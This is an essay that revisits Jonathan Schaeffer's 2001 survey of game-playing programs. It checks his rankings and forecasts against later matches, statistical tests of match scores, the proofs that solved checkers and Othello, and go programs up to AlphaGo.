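# Jonathan Schaeffer's 2001 survey of game-playing programs, "A Gamut of Games", and how its judgements held up

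## What the 2001 survey said and how it ranked the games

Jonathan Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* surveys computer programs that play board and card games and compares them with the best human players of the time. It appeared in the Fall 2001 issue of *AI Magazine*, published by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and covers eight games at length: backgammon, checkers, chess, Othello, Scrabble, bridge, go and poker.

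Attempts to program such games are almost as old as the computer. In 1950 Claude Shannon set out how a machine could choose chess moves. A year later Alan Turing had no machine to run his own chess algorithm, so he worked out its moves by hand, and it lost to a weak player. Arthur Samuel began a checkers program around the same time and worked on it for three decades, mainly because he wanted a program that learned. By 2001 the 1997 victory of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was famous, and Schaeffer wanted people to know about the field's other results too.

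The survey began as a book chapter. Marvin Zelkowitz, editor of the series *Advances in Computers*, suggested that Schaeffer write for volume 50 about the forty years since Samuel had covered computer games in volume 1. Schaeffer turned the material into a talk, *The Games Computers (and People) Play* (2000), for the AAAI-00 conference in Austin, Texas, and gave it again at Stanford that November. In the abstract for the Stanford talk, he complained that the field's results, apart from Deep Blue, "have not been widely disseminated". In the magazine article, he blamed his own community, which had done "a relatively poor job of selling the technology". The survey is therefore partly advocacy, and some passages read that way.

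Schaeffer was also judging his own work. He was a principal developer of Chinook, the checkers program that won a man-machine world title in 1994, and one of four people who wrote the poker program Poki. Despite this obvious conflict of interest, his verdicts did not consistently favour his own work. He put checkers in the top group but rated Poki a strong intermediate player at best.

The article opens with the techniques that made strong programs possible. It then covers the games computers had already won, the games researchers were still working on, and the future. For each of the main games, it gives a short history and describes the strongest program.

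### How the programs worked

Chess, checkers, Othello and go are games of perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole state of the game. Backgammon is one too, since the dice add chance but no hidden information. Poker, bridge and Scrabble are games of imperfect information, because players hold cards or tiles that others cannot see.

The branching factor of a game is the average number of legal moves in a position. Schaeffer gives roughly 40 for chess and 80 to 120 for shogi (Japanese chess). Two moves by each side can produce about 2.6 million sequences with 40 legal moves per turn, and 100 million with 100. Scrabble averages more than 700 legal plays per turn, and a rack with both blank tiles can allow more than 5,000.

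Alpha-beta search looks ahead through possible moves while skipping lines that cannot change the choice. Say a chess program has examined move A and found that the opponent's best reply leaves the game level. If the first reply it examines to move B wins the program's rook for nothing, the program can reject B without checking the other replies, because the opponent is free to take the rook. The saving depends on trying good moves first. Perfect ordering would reduce the 2.6 million sequences above to about 3,200, while the worst ordering would save nothing. According to Schaeffer, most of the strong programs ran within a small constant factor of the best case. They did this with refinements such as searching one move deep, then two, then three, and using each pass to order the moves for the next.

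A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and score the positions it has reached, using a formula or neural network called an evaluation function. The simplest one for chess counts a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, so a player who has won a rook for a knight is ahead by 2. For decades most programs used sums like this, with a few more features added. Putting expert knowledge into a machine had proved slow, and programmers, in Schaeffer's words, "traded quality of knowledge for speed of the program".

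Monte Carlo simulation examines a random sample of possible continuations instead of all of them. Suppose a Scrabble program is choosing between two words. For each word, it deals the opponent a random rack from the unseen tiles, plays a few turns ahead, notes the difference in points, and repeats this with another rack. If the first word comes out 12 points ahead on average and the second 9, it plays the first. Maven, Brian Sheppard's Scrabble program, typically ran 1,000 such simulations, each three turns long, before choosing a move in the early part of the game. It could not do this for 700 plays, so other routines first cut the list to a few dozen at most, and Maven could not play any good word they had cut that turn.

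Temporal-difference learning is a way for a program to improve its own evaluation function. Suppose a backgammon program puts its chance of winning at 60 percent, and one turn later at 50 percent. The later estimate is nearer the end of the game and probably better informed, so the program shifts the earlier one a little toward it. If V(s) is the estimate for a position s, s′ is the position that follows, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step, the rule is

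V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

With α at 0.1, the 60 percent becomes 59. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces V(s′), which bases the whole chain of estimates on a real outcome. When the evaluation function is a neural network, the program makes the change by adjusting the network's weights, which also affects its estimates for similar positions.

The leading example of this method was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerry Tesauro of IBM. Its network had about 300 inputs, 160 hidden units and some 50,000 weights. Tesauro's previous program had learned from the games of human experts, but TD-Gammon trained on close to 1.5 million games against itself. Schaeffer called the result "a major milestone in AI research".

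### The ranking

Schaeffer sorts the eight games into three groups. In the table, an "exhibition match" is an arranged contest, usually short, outside any official championship. An "endgame database" lists the exact result, under best play, of every position with no more than a certain number of pieces.

| Game | Schaeffer's wording | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | "better than all humans" | Title matches, ratings, an endgame database |
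| Othello | "better than all humans" | One exhibition match; tournaments between programs |
| Scrabble | "better than all humans" | Exhibition matches; analysis of the program's errors |
| Backgammon | "competitive with the human world champion" | A long exhibition match; analysis of the moves afterwards |
| Chess | "competitive with the human world champion" | Mainly one short exhibition match |
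| Bridge | "of current academic interest" | A test of card play without the bidding; a short exhibition match |
| Go | "of current academic interest" | Specialists' estimates of playing level, and their forecasts |
| Poker | "of current academic interest" | Internet games for play money; the programmers' own assessment |

The order depends on more than the amount of match evidence. Othello is a group above chess, although both rankings rest heavily on a six-game exhibition match against a world champion in 1997. This is partly because the Othello program, Logistello, won every game, while Deep Blue won narrowly. It is also partly because there was other evidence for Logistello. It had played in tournaments against other programs for years, and its author, Michael Buro, could explain why people struggle to look ahead in a game where one move flips so many discs. IBM had retired Deep Blue,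 so nobody could repeat the experiment. Schaeffer asks, "Of what value is a single, nonrepeatable data point?" and does not answer, though he leaves chess in the second group.

Scrabble is an exception in Schaeffer's ranking. He says that the unfinished games are hard for alpha-beta search because they either offer too many moves or hide information. Scrabble does both, yet he puts it in the top group. A Scrabble program has the large advantage of holding the whole dictionary in memory, which by then meant more than 100,000 words. But Maven also shows that computers can play a game well even when alpha-beta search doesn't suit it, if someone finds another method, which matters for bridge and poker, and perhaps more for go.

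The survey also has short entries on less studied games. Schaeffer considered programs for awari, an African game of moving stones between pits, "significantly stronger than all human players", and researchers had built databases of every position with 38 or fewer of the game's 48 stones. Shogi programs played at master level, but championship play was still a long way off. The best program for hex, a race to connect opposite sides of a board, could play competitively against strong players on smaller boards. In Amazons, where an opening position can offer several thousand moves, programs could not yet compete with strong human players.

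### The wider claims

Around the verdicts Schaeffer makes some larger claims about the field, often with an "one could argue" in front.

The survey's boldest claim concerns brute-force search, which examines enormous numbers of positions using little knowledge about each. AI researchers had long used the term as an insult. Schaeffer, citing the bridge programmer Matthew Ginsberg, suggests that the viability of brute force is "one of the main research results from games-related research". Chess is his best evidence. In 1982 Ken Thompson had linked a chess program's strength to the depth of its search, so the way to improve a program was to build a faster machine. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined two.

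Othello is evidence against taking this too far. Before the 1997 match, Buro had set Logistello against Bill, a leading program of the late 1980s. Logistello looking only three moves ahead was about as strong as Bill looking eight or nine ahead, because its evaluation function was so much better. Buro had fitted that function automatically from 11 million scored positions, rather than relying on an expert to write down rules. TD-Gammon, which added only small selective searches to its network, is further evidence. The survey's cases therefore support the narrower claim that search helps far more than early researchers expected, but that a learned evaluation function can replace much of it.

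Schaeffer also thought that the chess victory had done the field good by ending its preoccupation with chess. He writes that it "removed a ball and shackle", and researchers turned to games that needed other ideas. He gives no count of papers or projects, and as an author of checkers and poker programs he had reason to welcome the change. But John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, also thought that chess had narrowed the work. Schaeffer quotes him comparing computer chess to geneticists spending their effort since 1910 on breeding racing fruit flies. McCarthy wrote that this would produce some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

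Game programs were at the centre of AI in the 1950s and 1960s but had since lost standing within the field. Schaeffer attributes this partly to success, and adds that once people understand how to solve a problem, the techniques "become less 'AIish.'" He does not test this observation about researchers' attitudes, but it fits alpha-beta search. Refinements to alpha-beta spread to other search problems, though by his account few of the people using them knew where they came from.

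Schaeffer's most specific prediction about method is that Monte Carlo simulation and temporal-difference learning were "likely to play a more prominent role in the near future". He was more confident than his evidence justified. His evidence for simulation was working programs in Scrabble, bridge and poker. For temporal-difference learning, he had backgammon and early promise in chess and checkers, for which he cites a paper he wrote with two colleagues.

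Schaeffer's general direction was still right. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero as combining learned evaluation with search and self-play. Schaeffer had tied simulation to games with chance or hidden information, but one of its great successes came in go, which has neither. Stratego, a board game in which each side conceals the identity of its pieces, is closer to what he had in mind. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the program Ataraxos trained on 163 million games against itself. A second neural network predicts what the hidden pieces are, so that the program can search only plausible positions. Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to one, with four draws. Its learning method may not strictly be temporal-difference learning,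 but self-play and sampling what the opponent may be hiding are recognisably the two ideas that Schaeffer picked out.

### Video games as the next test bed

The survey's closing pages list research goals for games other than winning. A program can look up positions in an endgame database but doesn't learn general principles from them, and Schaeffer wanted methods that would extract those principles. He also wanted programs that could write readable commentaries on games. But his main proposal was to change the games.

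Schaeffer writes that researchers had taken up chess and checkers because those were the interesting challenges in the early days of computing. Home computers had since created an industry worth $20 billion a year whose products were "long on graphics and short on AI". The characters in these games followed simple rules, and players soon learned to predict them. Many people preferred online games such as *Ultima Online*, where the opponents were human. The industry therefore had a commercial need for believable characters, and researchers had a place to build them.

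Schaeffer took this case from John Laird and Michael van Lent, whose paper calling interactive games the "killer application" for human-level AI comes directly before his talk in the AAAI-00 proceedings. He agreed, calling computer games "the ideal application for developing human-level AI". He asked for a good character to play with or against, which is a different goal from beating a champion.

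Champion-level programs came before believable characters. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II (Google DeepMind, 2024), and OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat the reigning world champions 2–0 (lolnow.gg, *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the "best human team"*, 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions, using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *Results*). The best AI had scored 0.26 percent in March (ARC Prize, 2026). The nearest thing to Schaeffer's believable character may be PUBG Ally, a computer teammate for a commercial shooting game. Its language model makes the larger decisions, and a faster program handles movement and combat (Luo and colleagues).

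## Games counted as won: exhibition matches and computer proofs

Schaeffer counted checkers, Othello, Scrabble, backgammon and chess as won. He wrote that these games were "now the past" for research on strong play. Most of his evidence came from matches against leading players, and a short match can mislead. For some games, a computer can provide a second kind of evidence by working out the result when neither side makes a mistake.

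### The programs and their matches

Chinook's main feature was its endgame databases, which covered all 444 billion checkers positions with eight or fewer pieces. In 1990 it earned the right to play for the human world championship, but the checkers federations would not sanction the match and created a man-machine title instead. The champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He beat Chinook in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. After six draws in the 1994 rematch, Tinsley resigned the match and the title because of his health, and he died of cancer eight months later. Chinook therefore became champion without ever outscoring him.

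Deep Blue's main feature was speed, which came from 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. Kasparov beat it in 1996 by three wins to one, with two draws. In 1997 an improved version beat him by two wins to one, with three draws.

Logistello's strength was its evaluation function, which added up scores for 46 patterns of squares and used different scores at different stages of the game. In 1997 it won all six games against the Othello world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by a total of 264 discs to 120.

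In 1998, the backgammon champion Malcolm Davis beat TD-Gammon, a program with a self-trained neural network, by eight points over 100 games played in three days.

In 1997 Maven, the simulation-based Scrabble program, lost both games of a match to Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America. In March 1998 it beat the world champion, Joel Sherman, and the runner-up, Matt Graham, who played as a team, by six games to three. That July it beat Logan by nine games to five.

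### What the scores prove

One way to judge a score is to assume that the two sides are equally strong, ignore the draws, and ask how often the winner would do at least this well by luck. If n games had a winner and one side won k of them, the chance is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k games out of n. Logistello's six wins out of six give 1/64. Deep Blue's two wins out of three in 1997 give (3 + 1)/8, or 1/2. Three decisive games always produce a winner, and between equals it will be the computer half the time.

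| Match | Program's wins and losses | Draws | Chance that the winner does this well between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook–Tinsley, 1992 | 2–4 | 33 | 1 in 3 |
| Chinook–Tinsley, 1994 | 0–0 | 6 | No decisive games |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 1–3 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 2–1 | 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Logistello–Murakami, 1997 | 6–0 | 0 | 1 in 64 |
| Maven–Logan, 1997 | 0–2 | 0 | 1 in 4 |
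| Maven–Sherman and Graham, 1998 | 6–3 | 0 | 1 in 4 |
| Maven–Logan, 1998 | 9–5 | 0 | 1 in 5 |

Only Logistello's score is hard to attribute to luck. Even so, six straight wins don't show how much stronger it was, since a program that wins just 61 percent of its games will win six in a row about one time in 20. The wins alone therefore don't establish the belief, reported by Schaeffer, that the gap was "large and effectively unsurmountable". The wide average margin of 44 discs to 20 gives it more support. Caution was reasonable, because Othello programmers had been wrong before. In the early 1980s, the program Iago could predict 59 percent of experts' moves, which led to a claim that it was of world-championship strength, but it lost both its games against world-class players.

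Schaeffer called the chess data "insufficient" because Deep Blue had won a short exhibition match, while world championship matches had run from 16 to 48 games. The combined score of Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov supports this judgement. Kasparov won four games and Deep Blue won three, although the machine had improved between the matches.

Schaeffer was easier on Scrabble. Maven won 15 of its 23 games in 1998, and a result at least that good would happen about one time in ten between equal players. Counting its two losses in 1997 makes that about one in five. Schaeffer reasonably set those losses aside because the match was too short to show who was better, but he then wrote that Maven had won the nine-game match "convincingly". The odds also depend heavily on a single play. In the twelfth game of the 1998 match against Logan, Maven trailed by 98 points near the end, then played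 MOUTHPART and won by two, counting the bonus for Logan's leftover tiles. If Maven had lost that game, its record for the year would have been 14 wins out of 23, and the chance about one in five.

On the match scores alone, Schaeffer did not hold Scrabble to the standard he set for chess. But he had a better argument, from an analysis of the moves in the second Logan match. Maven lost about nine points a game through mistakes, and Logan about 40. Most of the points Maven lost came from programming errors, which Sheppard had since corrected, and from missed chances to exchange tiles. This evidence is more useful than the score because it removes much of the luck in drawing tiles. However, Schaeffer doesn't say how the analysts measured a mistake. If they used simulations like Maven's own, the method would have favoured Maven.

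*Beyond Leave Tables* (2025), a post on Cesar's Blog by a developer of the Scrabble program Macondo, gives the results of about 250,000 games between two programs. If the two players' scores vary independently, these results imply that the winning margin typically varies by a little over 90 points from game to game, and that a 31-point advantage would win about 63 percent of games, close to Maven's nine out of 14. That is a big advantage in Scrabble. In *Bayesian Rack Inference in Macondo* (2026), also on Cesar's Blog, a version of Macondo that could see all seven of its opponent's tiles won only about 62 percent of its games against the normal version. But it would take roughly 100 games to have a good chance of telling a 63 percent player from an equal one. Thomas (2011), in *Variance Decomposition and Replication In Scrabble*, argues that the random draw of tiles helps weaker players to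 win head-to-head matches. The verdict on Maven was probably right about Logan, but a claim about "all humans" needed more games against more people.

Chinook's matches against Tinsley do not support the claim that it was better than all humans at checkers. Schaeffer's evidence was that it had not lost a game since 1994 and that, when it retired, it was rated 200 points above the best human. On the chess scale, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score 75 percent of the points. Chinook's matches were much closer. When it defended its title against Don Lafferty in 1995, it won one game and drew 31, scoring 52 percent. Strong checkers players draw so often that a rating gap may not predict a match score well.

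Backgammon needs a different calculation because players can double the stakes and some wins count double or triple. If every game were worth one point, luck would typically move the score of a 100-game match between equals by about ten points, the square root of 100. Larger stakes make the swings bigger, so Davis's eight-point win is no evidence that he was the stronger player.

Davis and Tesauro both analysed the games afterwards and came to similar conclusions. Tesauro wrote that "we may have witnessed a superhuman level of performance", spoiled by one bad decision to raise the stakes to eight points. He estimated that this blunder lost 0.9 points on average and thought it had probably lost the match. The final margin was much larger, so the blunder could have decided the match only because of how the dice fell afterwards. His view of the program's play is more persuasive than his explanation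 of the defeat, but he was judging his own program.

An earlier match shows why such analysis is worth doing. In 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. Berliner then analysed the moves and found that his program had chosen wrongly in eight of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, and he concluded that Villa had played better.

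### Later matches

Schaeffer thought it "doubtful that this experiment will ever be repeated" in chess. Deep Blue never played again, but others soon repeated the experiment with programs that anyone could buy. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, with two wins each. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat him by two wins to none, with four draws, and in one of his losses he overlooked a checkmate in one move. If the two were equal, the computer would win both decisive games one time in four, so this match would not have met Schaeffer's standard either. The heaviest defeat came in 2005, when the chess machine Hydra won five games and drew one against Michael Adams, one of the top ten players in the world. An equal player would win all five decisive games one time in 32. By 2007 Schaeffer and his colleagues were citing Deep Fritz as an example of a superhuman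 program.

Later programs improved enough to settle the matter. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Today's engines, such as the free program Stockfish, are so much stronger again that there is no longer any point in a human playing them on equal terms. Grandmasters use them to check their own games.

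In Scrabble the newest evidence is less clear. Macondo's simplest player, HastyBot, picks the play with the highest total of points scored and value of tiles kept, without looking ahead. Its developer would bet that only a few dozen people in the world could beat it over 100 games. Sheppard likewise told Schaeffer that Maven's similar routine played championship-level Scrabble even without simulation. BestBot adds simulation, and Cesar's Blog estimates that perhaps a handful of people could beat it over 100 games.

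These are a developer's estimates. The nearest thing to a test of them is a best-of-100 series between BestBot and the American grandmaster Mack Meller, which was still under way when Woogles' *Are our bots rigged* (2024) appeared. Woogles, the playing site that hosts BestBot, expected a fairly close match and thought Meller somewhat unlikely to win. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, since a player who wins 45 percent of the games will still win such a series about one time in seven. Logan is still among the best players. The Justice's *Adam Logan crowned Scrabble champ* (2025) reports that he won the 2025 world championship against Nigel Richards, whom it calls the greatest player in the game's history. In 2001 Schaeffer ruled out any human equal to Maven, but about 25 years later the developer of BestBot, which is probably a stronger program, allows that a few people may be as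 good as it is.

Backgammon players have largely stopped testing themselves against programs in matches and now use them as the standard for judging play. eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program with neural networks of the same general kind as TD-Gammon's, estimates how much worse each of a player's moves is than the best one, and tournament players compare their error rates. This shows how much they trust the program, but it is slightly circular as a measure of strength because the program determines which moves count as best. The program can check a move by playing the position out many times with random dice, though it still uses its own evaluations to choose the moves in those games.

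### How a computer proves the result of a game

A proof has no sample size. To build an endgame database, a computer starts at the end of the game and works backwards, a method called retrograde analysis. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, sets out the basic steps:

1. The computer marks every position whose result the rules already decide. In checkers, for example, a player who has no legal move has lost.
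2. It looks for positions one move earlier. If the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is a win. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, it is a loss.
3. It repeats this for positions two moves from the end, then three, and so on.
4. When it finds no more wins or losses, it uses the rules to settle the positions that remain. In checkers, neither side can force a win from these, so they are draws.

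Checkers programmers build a table of results for every position with one piece, then two, then three. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result is already in the table. The difficulty is the number of positions, which grows from 120 with one piece and 6,972 with two to more than 400 billion with eight.

In 2001 researchers were well on the way to building a table of the whole game of awari, and Schaeffer expected that "a perfect computer player will soon be available". This came true in 2002, when John Romein and Henri Bal finished the table on a parallel computer with 144 processors. It gives the best move and exact score for all 889,063,398,406 positions that can arise, and shows that the starting position is a draw. This is called a strong solution because it covers every legal position, whereas a weak solution gives the result from the starting position and a strategy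 that secures it.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to store in a table, so Schaeffer's team combined a search from the starting position with a database of positions near the end of the game. They had to prove that each side can avoid losing. For Black, they needed to find only one good move in each position but had to consider every White reply. For White, the roles were reversed. They could stop searching a line of play once it reached the database, which gave the exact result. Lines reach the database sooner because captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces come off the board quickly.

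In 2001 Schaeffer wrote that in many games of checkers Chinook could already prove a draw within ten moves by each side, and he thought it "might be possible" to find the value of the starting position. His team had spent seven years, from 1989 to 1996, building the eight-piece databases, then stopped because the full problem was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, faster computers rebuilt the same databases in a month. By 2005 the databases covered every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, in 237 gigabytes. In the final year about 50 computers worked on the search from the starting position. According to the University of Alberta project's news page, the team solved checkers on April 29, 2007, proving that the game is a draw with perfect play.

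The search from the starting position examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game. It could skip the rest because proving that a side can secure a result requires only one adequate move for that side at each turn.

Schaeffer's team expected Othello to be the next popular game to be solved, and it was, though it took another 16 years. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that Othello, like checkers, is a draw. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, and an endgame database would be little help because the board fills up during play, and there are a vast number of ways to fill it, whereas checkers gets simpler as pieces leave the board. But every Othello move fills a square, so a game cannot last more than 60 moves, and a program can search a late position to the end.

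Takizawa therefore searched forward all the way, using a modified version of the Othello program Edax. He first listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as one, and had Edax estimate the result of each. He then picked 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. To check these predictions, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required Edax to search some 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

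Proving a result is much harder than playing well. A strong player can ignore a move that looks hopeless, but a proof has to show that it fails. Much of Takizawa's computing went on positions where one side was clearly ahead. Müller says the neural networks that play so well have been harder to use for solving games partly because a network takes time to evaluate each position, and a proof has to cover an enormous number of unlikely ones.

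Unlike a match, which shows how a program did against one person over a few days, a proof covers every possible opponent. Tinsley's withdrawal in 1994 had left open whether he or Chinook was the better player. No new match could settle that, but the proof shows that even Tinsley at his best could not have beaten a program that followed it. Schaeffer's team went slightly too far in arguing that this would establish computers as better than all fallible humans. The proof guarantees only that the program never loses, and a player who made no losing mistake would draw with it every time. It doesn't guarantee that the program will win if its opponent blunders. Takizawa says the same of his Othello program, which never loses but may miss such a win.

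The checkers proof also covers less of the tournament game than its title suggests. Serious players find the normal starting position dull, so they draw the first three moves at random from a list of openings. Schaeffer's team had to solve only 19 of these openings to settle the starting position, and they still planned to solve the rest when they announced the result.

There is no proof for the other three games, chess, backgammon and Scrabble. Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions. A game starts with 32 pieces, but the endgame databases covered only seven by 2012, and in 2023 Müller described work on eight as still in progress. In backgammon and Scrabble, even a perfect player would lose many games to bad dice or bad tiles, so a solution could give only the best average result. People still have to play games and count the results to find out who is stronger in practice. For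 Scrabble, Cesar's Blog estimates that measuring a program's winning rate to within one percentage point takes at least 10,000 games.

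## Go and shogi: forecasts of decades and what happened

Schaeffer expected people to stay ahead of programs for a long time in two major board games, go and shogi. He wrote that "go will continue to taunt AI researchers for many decades to come". He also cited Martin Müller, who wrote the go program Explorer, for the view that a world-championship program would take "many decades of research and development". For shogi he cited Hiroyuki Iida and two colleagues, and wrote that championship play was "still a few decades away".

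None of these forecasts included a year or a probability. If "a few decades" means at least 20 years and "many decades" at least 40, they pointed to 2021 or later for shogi and 2041 or later for go. In May 2017, programs beat the top-ranked go player in the world and the holder of one of shogi's leading titles.

### Why go looked so hard

In go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more than half the board. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto's *Go-bot, Go* (2014) puts the average number of legal moves per turn at more than 250, against about 40 in chess, so two moves by each side can produce about 3.9 billion sequences. Schaeffer concluded in 2001 that alpha-beta search alone had "no hope of producing strong play".

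Go positions were hard to score, which added to the difficulty of having so many moves to search. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta would cut those 3.9 billion sequences to about 125,000, which is not many for a computer, but the program would still have to score the positions it reached. A chess program can do this fairly well by counting pieces. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on which groups will survive, which may not become clear for dozens of moves.

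Programmers therefore tried to write down what good players know. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, identified more than 50 major components that a strong program needed, few of them easy to build. According to Schaeffer, a program was only as strong as the weakest of these components. Few of the leading programmers published their methods, so others could not easily build on them. Tournament rules limited every program to one ordinary processor and 30 minutes a game. This made contests fair and cheap to run, but gave programmers little reason to look for methods that would improve with more computing power.

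### How weak the programs were

Amateur go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 6 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each rank of difference. In 2001 the best programs were said to be as strong as 3 kyu, but Schaeffer reported that most experts put them at around 8 kyu, the level of a modest club player.

*Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes a game from August 1998 in which Müller, a 6-dan amateur, gave the program Many Faces a start of 29 stones and still won by six points. Most of the program's moves were reasonable. Its main mistake was to fight a stronger opponent on even terms when it could have played safe and kept part of its lead. A few months later, Many Faces won the Ing Cup, the main tournament for go programs.

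That game probably exaggerates the weakness, because Müller wrote go programs himself and presumably knew where to look for flaws. computer-go.info, a site that collects results between people and programs, warns that someone who keeps playing the same program can learn its flaws and improve by nine stones or more. In 1995 the program HandTalk, with a 13-stone start, beat two of three trainee professionals who had played it only once before. Such trainees are about as strong as a 6-dan amateur, which is 13 ranks above 8 kyu. Against people who did not know its flaws, HandTalk therefore played about as well as the experts' estimate would suggest.

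Either way, the programs were nowhere near professional level. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered a grand prize, which Schaeffer valued at about $1.5 million, for a program that could beat strong young players without a handicap. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, nobody won it. The foundation ended its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament, having paid only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

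Progress had also been slow. Müller (2017), in *Computer Go*, rates the first serious program, from the 1970s, at 15 to 20 kyu. Programs had reached 8 kyu by 2001, a gain of roughly ten ranks in 25 years. The best human players were about 16 ranks stronger, so at that pace programs would need another 40 years to catch them, which is consistent with the forecast of "many decades".

### Monte Carlo tree search

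Computer go began to improve faster in 2006, when Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone introduced Monte Carlo tree search and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a closely related algorithm called UCT. The idea of judging go positions by random play was older, and Müller (2015), in *Computer Go Research*, credits French researchers with reviving it.

The method gets round the lack of a good evaluation function by playing each game to the end, where the rules determine who has won. Schaeffer and his co-authors describe a cycle that the program repeats until it runs out of time:

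1. It starts at the current position and follows a stored tree of moves until it reaches a position at the edge of the tree.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position on the path it followed, and discards the rest of the random game.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

In the first step, the program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has barely tried. UCT chooses the move with the highest value of

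w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, w is how many of them the player making it won, N is the number that have gone through the position before it, and c is a constant. Say one move has won 60 simulations out of 100 and another 5 out of 10. With c set at 1, the first scores 0.82 and the second 1.19, so the program tries the second again, because ten simulations are too few to dismiss it. When time is up, the usual rule is to play the move with the most wins. A move that has won 65,000 simulations out of 100,000 is a safer choice than one that has won 7 out of 10.

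The method copes with 250 legal moves by growing the tree very unevenly. In one search by the program Fuego, Müller found that more than 14,000 of 18,000 simulations had gone to a single move. Fuego looked 13.5 moves ahead on average and 31 at most. Programmers also made the simulations more informative by adding a little Go knowledge, such as a preference for saving stones from immediate capture.

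Unlike the older methods, this one improved steadily with more computing power. In 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone head start. In 2009 Fuego won an even game on a 9-by-9 board against Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players. By 2012 Zen could beat the professional Takemiya Masaki on the full board with a four-stone head start.

Then progress slowed. In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues rated the best programs as very strong amateurs and wrote that they would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters. Schaeffer no longer predicted "many decades", but he gave no new date. In his 2015 talk, Müller still called the gap to the best players large and said a program might never win a match against them. The day before, two professionals had beaten Zen despite giving it four stones.

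### AlphaGo

The programs still had no way to tell who was ahead without playing the game out. Müller recalls that before AlphaGo, programmers thought go knowledge useful for choosing moves but "hopeless for position evaluation". The first sign of change came in 2014 and 2015, when two groups trained deep neural networks on records of expert games to predict moves. One network, by Chris Maddison and colleagues, predicted the expert's move 55.2 percent of the time. Müller thought such a network, even without search, played nicer-looking go than Fuego, though it made a few blunders in each game.

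AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, combined networks of this kind with Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind first trained a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, to imitate strong players. A second copy then played millions of games against itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. This improved copy played another 30 million games, and DeepMind took one random position from each and labelled it with the game's result. A network trained on many positions from the same game could have memorised them, because they would have been nearly identical and had the same label.

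The value network learned from those 30 million positions to estimate the chance of winning from any position. This gave go programs the evaluation function they had lacked, and nobody had to program in what makes a position good. During a game, the policy network directed the search towards plausible moves. AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulation.

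| Match | Score | Chance that the winner does this well between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, European champion, October 2015 | 5–0 | 1 in 32 |
| Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | 1 in 5 |
| Fast online games against many top players, by January 2017 | 60–0 | Less than 1 in a billion billion |
| Ke Jie, ranked first in the world, May 2017 | 3–0 | 1 in 8 |

The match against Lee Sedol had the largest audience, but at five games it was shorter than Deep Blue's match with Kasparov. By the standard Schaeffer had applied to chess, it could not show who was better. The online games are much stronger evidence. Their short time limits favoured the computer, but even tired or hurried professionals would not lose 60 games in a row to an equally strong opponent.

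In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had started with only the rules. According to the British Go Association, it was stronger than the original AlphaGo after 40 days of playing itself. It used a single network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it dropped the simulations. After each game, training shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search had preferred, and its estimates towards the actual result. A better network improved the search, which then produced better games to train on. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, applied the same method to go, chess and shogi (Somers 2018, *How the Artificial-Intelligence Program AlphaZero Mastered Its Games*).

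None of these programs plays perfectly. DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. White won 38 and Black won 12. Müller points out that with perfect play one colour would always win. The colour that should have won must therefore have made a mistake in at least 12 of the games.

### Shogi

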